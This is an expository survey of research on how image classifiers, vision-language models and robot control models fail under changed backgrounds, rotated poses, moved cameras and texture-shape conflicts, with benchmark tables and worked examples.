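Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP. The table supports this to some extent. Among models that score about 85% on the easy photographs, OpenAI's CLIP loses 15 points and the ImageNet-trained network loses 10. However, the test favours this result because it was built from CLIP's failures, which makes it harder for CLIP and its relatives than for other networks. *From What to How* (2025) reports the opposite ranking, with CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear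 classifiers. Its test pictures came partly from a list of spurious features already known from a standard dataset. The ranking of model families therefore depends on which models' failures were used to build the test.

Wang's team also give a mathematical reason why learning from captions doesn't remove the problem. In their simplified picture, the object is a feature of strength 1 with noise σ, and the background is a less noisy feature of strength μ that matches the object in a share p of the training pictures, with p close to 1. For a linear version of CLIP, they prove that the error on pictures with a conflicting background is at least about 1 − Φ(κ). Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ has the same sign as

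σ² + 2 − 2μp.

Once μp exceeds 1 + σ²/2, κ is negative and the model is wrong more than half the time. A strong background that nearly always matches therefore overrides the object, as it did for the cows and camels. The team confirmed part of this in an experiment where each of nine classes appeared on its own background colour 80% of the time. Fine-tuning with CLIP's training objective protected the model no better than ordinary training.

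### Is the background to blame?

A drop in accuracy from the easy group to the hard group could have several causes. Each animal has, on average, about 159 easy and 132 hard photographs. At 50% accuracy, the difference between two groups of that size varies by chance with a standard deviation of 5.9 points, so a 5-point threshold will include some animals for which the background makes no difference. Chance can't explain a 15-point drop in models that weren't used in the selection. But a photograph that is hard for one CLIP model, for whatever reason, will often be hard for others.

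Other features of an image, such as the animal's pose, can change with the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree usually has them folded. CounterAnimal compares flamingos in water with flamingos in the sky, so it also compares standing birds with flying ones.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested the role of the background by removing it. A segmentation program outlined the separate objects in each photograph. The researchers kept the animal, replaced the rest with grey, cropped the picture to the animal and enlarged it. For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap between the easy and hard groups shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that the background did not cause the whole gap.

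They took the animal to be whichever outlined object gave the correct label the highest probability. Using the label this way could have biased the result, but it made little difference to the gap, which was 8.8 points when they instead chose the object by how certain a group of CLIP models was about it. A more serious problem is that cropping also makes the animals more similar in size, so some of the 6.5-point improvement may have nothing to do with the background.

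Removing the background barely changed the gaps for two models trained on filtered data. They stayed at about 10 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp and about 6 points for a larger ViT-H/14. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that these gaps can't come only from reliance on backgrounds, which seems right. Something about how the animals appear, such as their pose or the branches in front of them, must make the hard group harder.

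Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, give the background an even smaller role. Their method groups similar patches of a picture into clusters, then blocks the model from using one cluster at a time. If s is the original match between the picture and a label, and s_k is the match with cluster k blocked, the cluster's importance is its share of the total loss:

w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

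Applying this method to the label the model chose produces a map of the areas that supported that label. A segmentation program marks the object and the background, and the researchers classify a mistake as background-driven or object-driven depending on which the map overlaps more.

By this measure, the background drove only 6.7% of the mistakes that CLIP's ViT-B/16 made on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background drove 6.2% of the mistakes in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group, or 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. Background-driven mistakes therefore account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the groups' error rates. Most mistakes (60.4%) were confusions between animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

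This is well below the result of the removal test, where the background accounted for up to 6.5 of 15.0 points. The different CLIP models used in the two studies may explain part of the gap, but the attribution method probably also misses some of the background's influence. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a polar bear is standing on grass. Its body supports the label "polar bear" with a score of 9.5 and "brown bear" with 9, and the grass adds 1 to "brown bear". The model answers "brown bear", by 10 to 9.5, but would have answered correctly without the grass. Because the animal supplied 90% of the support for "brown bear", the method still classifies the mistake as object-driven, a confusion between similar animals.

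The map also can't show the effect of something missing from the picture. If a model recognises polar bears partly by snow, it has less evidence to identify a bear on bare ground, but the map can't highlight snow that isn't there. The 6.7% is better read as the share of mistakes in which the background was the main evidence for the wrong answer. A different background might have prevented a considerably larger share.

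### Backgrounds changed by an image editor

In the same study, Agarwal and colleagues found that the same ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on pictures with changed backgrounds than on the originals. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a railway track. The resulting 33,000 pictures are part of a benchmark called COVAR.

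The losses varied widely around the average. Chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes lost little or nothing, while alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that feed in streams) lost more than 50 points.

A drop of 23.8 points in accuracy doesn't directly contradict a 6.7% share of mistakes, because the two figures measure different things on different pictures. CounterAnimal's hard backgrounds are places where the animals really were, while COVAR includes sharks in living rooms. Applying the attribution method to COVAR gives the background a 15.6% share of mistakes. Accuracy there was 52.2%, so background-driven mistakes make up 7.5% of all the edited pictures. They would make up about 2.2% of the original pictures if the 9.1% share of mistakes that the team found for ImageNet as a whole holds for these classes. By this method, then, the background accounts for only about 5 of the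 23.8 points, although it is the only thing the researchers meant to change.

The editing may account for part of the difference. The researchers told Emu2 to keep the object intact, but it may still have altered details such as a lizard's skin. COVAR also has no equivalent of Mixed-Same, the version of ImageNet-9 that shows how much accuracy drops from pasting alone. For ResNet-50, the background gap made up 30% of the total loss on random backgrounds when the network had trained on ImageNet, and 69% when it had trained on the nine classes. If the same range applied to COVAR, the backgrounds would explain 7 to 16 of the 23.8 points. This estimate is rough because an image editor makes different errors from a cut-and-paste program.

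Damage from editing can't easily explain which wrong answers CLIP gave. When the background was railway tracks, it tended to answer "locomotive" or "bullet train" even if the object was something else, and it labeled a spider on a beach as a crab. Blurring or distortion might lead to many wrong labels for the spider, but there is no reason those labels should match the new background.

The attribution method also has a flaw that matters more in COVAR than in CounterAnimal. The researchers asked the segmentation program to mark the named object and any other "foreground objects". If the editor puts a spider in a crowded market and CLIP names something on a stall, the mistake can count as object-driven, although the stall came with the new background. Probably both explanations are partly right, and the editing exaggerates the background's effect while the attribution understates it. Comparing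 each object in a usual and an unusual setting, both edited by Emu2, would largely cancel the damage from editing. COVAR already has many of the pictures needed, such as sharks in the ocean and in a living room.

Shrinking the object made the background matter more. When the researchers extended the scenery around each object so that the object filled less of the picture, the same CLIP model's accuracy fell to 25.0% and the background's share of its mistakes rose to 33.9%. The model recognised an elephant on a railway track, for example, but called it a freight car when it filled less of the picture.

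Across 18 CLIP-type models, accuracy on pictures with edited backgrounds ranged from 47.9% to 65.2%. The background caused 15.9% of the mistakes made by the most accurate model, a ViT-H/14 trained on five billion filtered pictures, about the same share as for the much smaller ViT-B/16. Because the ViT-H/14 made fewer mistakes overall, the background caused it to misclassify 5.5% of all pictures, compared with 7.5% for the ViT-B/16.

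### Background tests in 2026

If a model stored the animal and its surroundings separately, one could delete the surroundings from its internal description of a picture without harming recognition. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, test many ways of doing this on several datasets, including CounterAnimal. Each method finds a direction v in the list of numbers h with which the network describes a picture, such that pictures with a certain property lie further along v. It then removes that component:

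h′ = h − (v·h)v

The researchers check whether the removal causes collateral damage, meaning lower accuracy on pictures that never had the property. A linear support vector machine isolated properties best, but removing the directions it found still caused some collateral damage. The network's representations of different properties therefore overlap, at least along those directions.

*SWORDBENCH* uses DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP, which date from 2021 to 2023, and COVAR's newest models date from early 2025. The large general-purpose models of late 2026 are much more capable, and a background gap measured on older image networks is a poor guide to theirs. ImageNet-9 and CounterAnimal could be run on the newer models, but some of them were probably trained on these photographs because their training data is web-scale, so newly edited or newly taken pictures would give a cleaner measurement.

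## Unusual viewpoints, poses and rotated pictures

A new background leaves the object's own pixels unchanged. Turning the object changes them, and the old picture doesn't contain enough information to work out the new one. Suppose a camera looks at a mug from some distance, and a point on the mug lies x centimetres to the right of its centre, y centimetres above it and z centimetres nearer to the camera. The picture records x and y but not z. If someone turns the mug on the table by an angle θ, the point's new horizontal position is

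x′ = x cos θ + z sin θ

which depends on the missing depth z. Turning the mug also hides some parts, brings others into view and changes the outline, for instance when the handle disappears behind the body.

Image-plane rotation by an angle φ is much simpler:

x′ = x cos φ − y sin φ

y′ = x sin φ + y cos φ

Rotating a picture by an angle φ uses only information already in the picture, so if φ is known, the picture can be rotated back with at most the corners lost. This doesn't work when the object itself has turned, because the new view can show sides that were hidden before. To recognise the object, a network must have learned what those sides look like, either from photographs of similar objects or by learning in general how solid objects look as they turn.

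### Why photographs cover few of the possible poses

An object can turn about three axes, so it has many distinct poses. The share of all orientations that lie within an angle θ of a given one is (θ − sin θ)/π, with θ in radians. For 20 degrees this is 0.22%, so a training set needs at least 446 photographs of an object to include one within 20 degrees of every orientation, even if the poses are perfectly spaced. For 10 degrees the minimum is about 3,550. ImageNet has about 1,280 training photographs per class, and these also have to cover differences in design, lighting and surroundings.

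Real photographs, like those of ImageNet's upright chairs, are far from evenly spread across an object's possible poses. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) compare this with a child's experience, which includes toys in every position but heavy furniture in only a few. Engineers can vary a training set by blurring or recolouring any photograph, but Abbas and Deny (2022) note in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* that turning the objects in a large collection of photographs would be technically difficult.

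ObjectNet couldn't separate the effects of pose and viewpoint from those of lighting, clutter and object design, so several teams used computer graphics to rotate objects without changing anything else.

### Turning objects in a renderer

For *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models of vehicles and street objects and kept the best 30, each from a different ImageNet class. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet. It classified 83% of ordinary views correctly, using 36 views of each object, compared with 77% on ImageNet itself, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a serious problem. They then placed the objects in random poses against plain grey. The median accuracy across the 30 objects fell to 3.09%, hence the paper's statement that networks misclassify 97% of an object's poses.

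That figure reflects changes in position as well as rotation, because "pose" in this paper includes both. The random draws moved the objects off centre and up to 28 units away, whereas the ordinary views were 4, 6 or 8 units away. If both tests used the same scale, about 70% of the random draws placed the object farther away than any ordinary view, and at 28 units it would look less than a third as wide as at 8. Correct answers were concentrated at close range.

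They were also concentrated at certain angles. When the team fixed a fire truck's position and varied only two rotation angles, the network's ability to recognise it changed radically. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees could be enough to make a correct answer wrong. The network was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side.

AlexNet and ResNet-50, which were also trained on ImageNet, misclassified 99.9% and 99.4% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong. This overlap is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems, because it would be nearly as large by chance if those networks also get about 97% of random poses wrong.

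Abbas and Deny chose 17 objects that ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time when nearly upright. They rendered each object on two suitable backgrounds and a grey one, keeping its position and distance fixed. They turned it about one axis at a time and made a picture every two degrees, which gave 27,540 pictures in total. Across 38 networks, top-1 accuracy was on average 29.5 percentage points lower in unusual poses than within 10 degrees of upright. The losses ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points.

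Networks trained on more pictures generally lost less accuracy. Those trained on the competition version of ImageNet did worst, those trained on the full ImageNet did better, and most of those trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more did better still. Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, trained on 300 million pictures, lost the least. But Abbas and Deny found that the number of pictures was not the only factor. A much smaller network trained in the same way on the same 300 million pictures did no better than many networks trained on fewer pictures, and SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did not beat Noisy Student. One possible reason is that Noisy Student's training included rotated and slanted copies of its pictures, while SWAG's included only cropped and mirrored ones.

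All the networks were weakest when the object had turned by 90 degrees in depth. This may be because a quarter turn can point the end of a long object at the camera, giving it an unfamiliar outline. A half turn about a vertical axis leaves a familiar shape, since from a distance an object's outline from behind is the mirror image of its outline from the front.

The researchers also rotated objects within the plane of the picture while keeping the background upright. Most networks did only slightly better on these pictures than on pictures of objects turned in depth. When the background was rotated together with the object, the best networks improved, but most of the weaker ones got worse. Abbas and Deny think the upright background had helped the weaker networks, while the mismatch between an upright scene and a tilted object had hurt the best ones.

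Accuracy falls further when several changes are combined. Turning an object about all three axes lowered accuracy by a further 6 to 16.5 percentage points, and changing its size as well brought the total loss to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on turned objects by the accuracy on resized objects predicted the accuracy on objects with both changes well. A network that is right 80% of the time after one change and 70% after the other would be right about 56% of the time after both. This helps to explain why Alcorn's team, who changed three angles, the distance and the position together, measured an accuracy of only 3%.

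Real photographs gave a milder result. Abbas and Deny tested networks on frames from videos that people made while walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same ten classes, though four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on both. Someone walking around a bicycle films it from the front, side and back but never upside down, so these videos test viewpoint more than pose.

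### Whether experience with one object helps with another

A network wouldn't need to see every object from every side if it could learn from some objects how appearance changes as an object turns, and apply this to the rest. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They arranged pictures in a grid, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each viewpoint, and withheld some of the cells. They trained networks on different numbers of the remaining cells, keeping the total number of pictures the same. One collection showed toy vehicles on a turntable, and another had 15,000 rendered street scenes with five models of car.

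Networks trained on more combinations did substantially better on the withheld ones, but somewhat worse on new pictures of combinations they were trained on. The researchers checked that the improvement did not come simply from training views being closer to the withheld views. Individual artificial neurons also became more specialised, with some responding to a particular car seen from any direction and others to a particular viewing direction for any car.

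However, the test was fairly easy. The training images included every car and every viewing direction, so only the combinations were new, and the directions in the street scenes spanned just 90 degrees. The networks also had to identify the viewpoint, and the main results combine both tasks into one score.

*Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) describes a harder test with 50 model aeroplanes. The networks were trained on 10 to 40 of the aeroplanes seen from all sides, and on the rest in only a narrow range of orientations, such as nose down. They then had to identify individual aeroplanes from the second group in new orientations. Their accuracy rose as more aeroplanes were shown from all sides, but only for orientations that amounted to rotating a familiar view within the image plane, a change that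 can be undone using the pixels alone.

Part of this limit is unavoidable, since nobody can tell two aeroplanes apart by undersides they have never seen. Recognising an object as an aeroplane should be easier, because the training set may show the undersides of other aeroplanes.

Even for image-plane rotation, what a network learns from one class doesn't always carry over to another. Perin and Deny rotated handwritten digits in steps of 45 degrees and trained three types of network on every digit at every angle, except that one digit never appeared upright. The networks did about as well on new pictures at familiar angles as on the training pictures. They did much worse on the missing upright digit, and more than 1,000 passes through the training data did not help.

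Their explanation treats a very wide network as a kernel machine, which labels a new picture by comparing it with every training picture. The network's architecture determines the similarity score k(x, x′) used in the comparison. An upright 5 therefore tends to be labelled correctly if 5s tilted by 45 degrees to either side resemble it more than upright 3s and 6s do. The network can succeed when the angles are closely spaced or the classes are very different, but it has not learned a general rule that a rotated digit is still the same digit. As the theory predicts, accuracy on the missing digit rose when the researchers used smaller steps between angles.

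Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning such a rule unless it is built into the architecture. That is a strong conclusion to draw from results on digits and a theory that assumes the similarity score stays fixed during training, when in real networks it changes. Cooper and colleagues did find some transfer, perhaps because aeroplanes share parts. An artificial neuron that responds to a wing at many angles is useful for all of them.

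### People and networks on the same turned objects

People recognise turned objects very well if they have time to look. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, rendered 147 pictures of 51 kinds of object without a background. The objects were upright in 51 pictures and turned in 96. For each picture, the viewer chose between two names, so guessing would score 50%.

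Half of the 24 participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed immediately, to interrupt further processing. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took about two seconds on average to answer. The researchers gave the same choices to five networks that only classify images and to seven models trained on images and text.

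| Viewer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP (a successor to CLIP) | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best of the five image classifiers | 100% | 70.1% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
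| Average of the five image classifiers | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The differences are larger than they look, because a viewer who recognised nothing would still be right half the time by guessing. If a viewer recognises a share r of the objects and guesses the rest, the score is r + (1 − r)/2. By this formula, SWAG recognised 40% of the turned objects and people with unlimited time recognised 98%. Claude 3 Opus scored below chance, possibly because the researchers counted any answer other than the two names as wrong.

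All five image classifiers scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by no more than 10 degrees, so the artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the classifiers' errors.

The researchers themselves raise a more serious concern about how they selected the pictures. They used the network that had done best in Abbas and Deny's study to choose both the poses and the wrong names. For each object, they picked one turned picture that this network had classified correctly and, where possible, one that it had got wrong. The wrong name was usually the network's incorrect answer or its second choice. This may have made the test harder for other networks than for people. For one picture, for instance, the choice was between a stretcher and a matchstick. The image classifiers failed, presumably because the stretcher's thin legs look like matches, but a person would hardly consider a matchstick.

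The five image classifiers averaged 80.0% on the turned pictures that were classified correctly by the network used to select the pictures, and 54.2% on those it got wrong. The 67.1% in the table weights the two groups equally, although this network fails on far fewer than half of all poses. If it fails on 15% to 30% of random poses, the five classifiers would average 72% to 76% across random poses. People would still be well ahead, since even on the easier group they scored nearly 100% with unlimited time, while SWAG scored 82%.

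How people use the extra time is uncertain. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may accumulate evidence, pass signals back and forth between visual areas, or move the eyes to examine one part of the picture after another. Most of the improvement came between 40 and 150 milliseconds, too early for eye movements to explain it. The classifiers process each picture in a single pass of fixed length, so more viewing time can't improve their accuracy.

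People limited to 40 milliseconds of viewing scored about the same as the image classifiers, but they made different mistakes. The classifiers tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, often because a detail was misleading. People struggled when an object's overall shape was ambiguous, as with a jellyfish that looked like a lampshade.

By 2024, one model, Gemini, could match people on this test. The reason it did so much better than the others is unclear. Its training data may have included more unusual views, or it may have been better at checking each of the two names against the picture, which the image classifiers had no way to do. With only 96 turned pictures, small differences such as the one between GPT-4o and SigLIP could be due to chance, but Gemini's lead of about 13 points over GPT-4o is too large to be.

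### Shifted and flipped pictures

Madan and colleagues cite several studies in which convolutional networks struggled with images that had been shifted or rotated in the image plane. These include *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* by Engstrom and others (2019) and the paper by Azulay and Weiss on small image transformations. Shifts and image-plane rotations should be easier to cope with than a turn in depth, since they hide no part of the object.

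The struggle with shifts is surprising at first, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position. If the picture shifts, the filters' outputs shift with it, and their total stays the same. Azulay and Weiss explain the failure by subsampling, the practice of keeping only some of the outputs to save computation. Suppose a filter that detects edges gives these outputs along a row:

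0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0

Keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves 0, 8, 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, and the same step leaves 0, 0, 0, so the network loses the edge. A ResNet halves the resolution five times, from 224 pixels across to 7, so only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are sure to leave the total unchanged, apart from effects at the borders.

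Blurring the outputs slightly before discarding any of them reduces the problem. Replacing each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, turns the original row into 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0. Subsampling then leaves 0, 4, 0 for the original row and 0, 2, 2 for the shifted one, so the total is 4 in both cases.

Changes in geometry and resolution still reduce the accuracy of vision-language models. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available models on pictures altered in 49 ways. On MMBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about pictures, flipping the picture vertically lowered accuracy by 10.3 points on average. Of 42 other alterations at their highest strength, including heavy noise and compression, only three lowered it more: a distortion like rippling rubber, a blur like that of a zooming lens, and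 a change of resolution called "upsample". The largest loss for any model was 34 points. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points.

The 10.3-point drop for upside-down flips probably overstates how much trouble the models had in recognising things. The researchers left the questions and answers unchanged, but the flip can change the correct answer to a question about what is above or below something, and it makes any writing in the picture hard to read. A horizontal flip, which keeps every object upright, lowered scores by 6.9 points. If the two flips spoil about the same number of questions, turning objects upside down accounts for only about 3 of the 10.3 points.

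### Naming the object and naming its rotation

Making a network better at recognising a rotated cow can make it worse at estimating how far the cow has rotated. A network that represents the cow identically at every angle is ideal for recognition, but its representation contains no information about the angle.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested the second task in *RotBench* by rotating photographs 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees counter-clockwise and asking models which angle applied. They had removed pictures that look much the same when rotated, such as a tabletop seen from above. The results below are for 50 pictures at each angle.

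| Viewer | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 65% | 85% | 21% |

The models recognised upright pictures and most upside-down ones, but did poorly on pictures lying on their side (rotated by 90 or 270 degrees). If a model can tell that a picture is on its side, but not which way it was turned, its scores for these two angles will add up to 100%, however it divides its guesses. GPT-5's scores add up to exactly 100%, and the other models' to less, so none of them showed any ability to tell the two directions apart in this test. GPT-5 did somewhat better when the researchers asked only whether a picture had been turned clockwise or counter-clockwise.

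One possible cause is that a model's image network treats mirror images as alike, which makes sense for most objects. When a photograph of a house is turned counter-clockwise, the roof points left. In a mirror the roof points right, just as it does when a mirrored house is turned clockwise. A network that treats a house and its mirror image as alike therefore can't tell the two turns apart. It can still tell when a house is upside down, because the house stays upside down in the mirror. This would produce the pattern in the table, but it can't fully explain it, because the models in *VLM-RobustBench* did react to horizontal flips.

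Extra training did not fully solve the problem. Niu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,000 other photographs. Its accuracy on upside-down pictures rose from near zero to about 80%, but for pictures rotated 90 or 270 degrees, accuracy at one angle rose whenever accuracy at the other fell.

A voting method worked better for GPT-4o. The researchers rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked about all four versions, subtracted the added rotation from each answer and took the most common result. Whatever the original angle, one of the four versions is upright and one is upside down, and GPT-4o was usually right about those. It also tends to answer "90 degrees" for sideways pictures, which makes one of the two sideways answers correct, so the right angle usually gets three of the four votes. Accuracy rose from 21% to 86% at 270 degrees and from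 65% to 88% at 90 degrees. But the method takes four times as much computation and assumes that every picture was turned by one of four known angles.

### When a robot's camera moves

Vision-language-action models control a robot arm using camera pictures and a written instruction. Changes of viewpoint are especially hard for them because they must locate objects as well as recognize them. If the camera never moves during training, a model can learn the shortcut of inferring an object's position on the table directly from its position in the picture.

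In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in a simulator. They tested models trained on a standard set of tasks, changing one thing at a time, such as the camera's position and angle or the textures of the table and background.

| Model | Unchanged | New background | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 4.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 15.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 92.5% | 16.8% |
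| OpenVLA-OFT, with wrist camera | 97.1% | 92.4% | 59.7% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 67.7% | 66.4% |

Six of the ten models succeeded more than 90% of the time under the original conditions. Moving the camera cut the success rate to below 30% for three of them and to between 58% and 60% for the other three. Changing the background lowered the success rate far less for all six.

The second camera on the robot's wrist makes some of these results look better than they should. Fei and colleagues moved only the scene camera, so a model could still rely on the wrist camera's unchanged view. When they blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded 43% to 67% of the time. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist view in all its experiments because it gives the model a shortcut that moving the scene camera doesn't affect. A score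 of 60% on the standard test may partly reflect a model's ability to work without the scene camera.

Moving the wrist camera causes the same problem. Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) report in *AnyCamVLA* that a shift of 3 centimetres can halve the success rate. They correct the robot model's input without changing the model itself. A second network, trained on many views of simulated scenes, uses the pictures from the moved cameras to generate what the cameras would have seen from their original positions. After the scene camera had moved, a model called π0.5 succeeded 94.5% of the time with this correction and 69.9% without it. No fixed operation on the pixels could do this, because the second network has to fill in depth and hidden surfaces from what it has learned about other scenes. The method also requires the exact positions of the cameras before and after the move.

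Success rates for other 2026 robot models still vary widely when the camera moves in LIBERO-Plus, and a new viewpoint remains much harder for them than a new background. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one model succeeds only 9.8% of the time, although it handles sensor noise better than any of its competitors. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reaches 69.7% by describing movements relative to a local frame that depends on what the robot sees, instead of in fixed room coordinates. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 94.1% with new backgrounds but 60.9% with a moved camera. Its best competitor reached about 76% with the moved camera.

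Viewpoint also affects how well general vision-language models operate simulated appliances. *VISTA* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) increased success rates by up to 2.1 times by choosing better camera positions. However, any viewer, including a person, would get part of this gain, because a better position can reveal a hidden button.

Stronger general models seem to handle a change of viewpoint better. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests how well models can judge from pictures how far a task has progressed, with the demonstration filmed from either the same viewpoint or a different one. A small model trained for the task was much worse at putting the stages in order when the viewpoint differed, with its rank correlation falling from 84.0 to 67.8 (100 would be a perfect order). GPT-5's correlation was 89.4 in both cases, but its estimates of the amount of progress became less accurate, with the error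 rising from 14.6 to 20.5. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so these figures probably understate what the best models can now do.

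## Cues that people overlook: texture, watermarks and camera traces

Anyone who looks through enough of ImageNet's chairs will notice that nearly all of them stand upright in rooms. Some other cues are much easier to miss, such as the surface patterns of objects, lettering on the pictures of a few classes, and traces of the camera and file format that people can't see.

### Cats with elephant skin

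Texture is a pattern that looks much the same across a surface, such as fur or wrinkled skin. Researchers widely assumed that networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether texture matters more than shape. They had reason to suspect that it does, because a network that could examine only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, and so could not learn how distant parts fit together, still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet.

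Their test used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. It produced 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture came from different classes, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. All four networks in the test had already classified every source picture correctly. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, then clicked one of 16 icons.

| Viewer | Chose the shape's class | Chose the texture's class |
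|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These shares count only the answers that matched one of the two classes. People and networks often gave another answer, so ResNet-50 named the texture in fewer than 78% of all the pictures.

The team tested whether the training photographs caused this preference for texture by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, classified by shape rather than texture in 81% of conflicts. The architecture was the same as before, so the preference for texture must have come largely from the photographs. The small-patch network's accuracy was only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures.

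Unlike the biases in earlier sections, texture cues also hold outside the dataset, since elephants have wrinkled skin everywhere. A network that relies on texture makes mistakes mainly on drawings, statues and toys. In *Do ImageNet-Trained Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Wang et al. (2025) found a related weakness in both convolutional networks and transformers, which learned shortcuts based on particular spatial frequencies, or scales of detail. Most of these shortcuts matched textures. They could work well on shifted test sets that preserved texture, but they lowered accuracy on artistic renditions.

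### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the original conclusion on the basis of three objections to the test. The transferred textures also carried colour and pieces of shape. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

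Their own test weakens one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. Cutting a picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares destroys the overall outline, and a 6 by 6 grid breaks up the object's parts too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges reduces texture, and converting the picture to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 ImageNet pictures altered in these ways. The figures below are shares of each person's or network's accuracy on the unaltered pictures.

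| Viewer | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |

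Burgert's team conclude that ImageNet networks rely mainly on local shape, such as an ear or a wheel, and that modern training makes them less dependent on it. The shuffling result is good evidence that texture isn't all these networks use. The squares of the 6 by 6 grid were about 37 pixels wide, and a piece of elephant skin that size still looks like elephant skin after it moves. A network that used only texture should therefore have kept most of its accuracy. (Shuffling also creates false edges, which may have confused the basic ResNet-50 more than networks whose training included pictures with pieces cut out.)

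The comparison between texture and shape is weaker because the two treatments differ in strength. In the team's measurements, at nearly the same settings, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would probably have reduced the networks' accuracy more.

Comparing the networks with people partly avoids this problem, since both saw the same treated pictures. When texture was reduced, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%, or ten times as much. When the parts were broken up, people lost 24% and the network lost 72%, or three times as much. The network depended on both cues more than people did, and the difference was proportionally larger for texture.

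The first test shows which cue determines the classification when two cues disagree, while the second shows how much accuracy falls when one cue is weakened. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a network deciding between "cat" and "elephant" gets log-odds of 3 in favor of "cat" from a cat's shape and 4 from its fur. If elephant skin replaces the fur, the total is 3 − 4 = −1, and the network classifies the image as "elephant". If the fur is blurred away, the shape's log-odds of 3 still give "cat" a probability of 95%. This network would follow texture in every such conflict but lose almost no accuracy when texture is removed.

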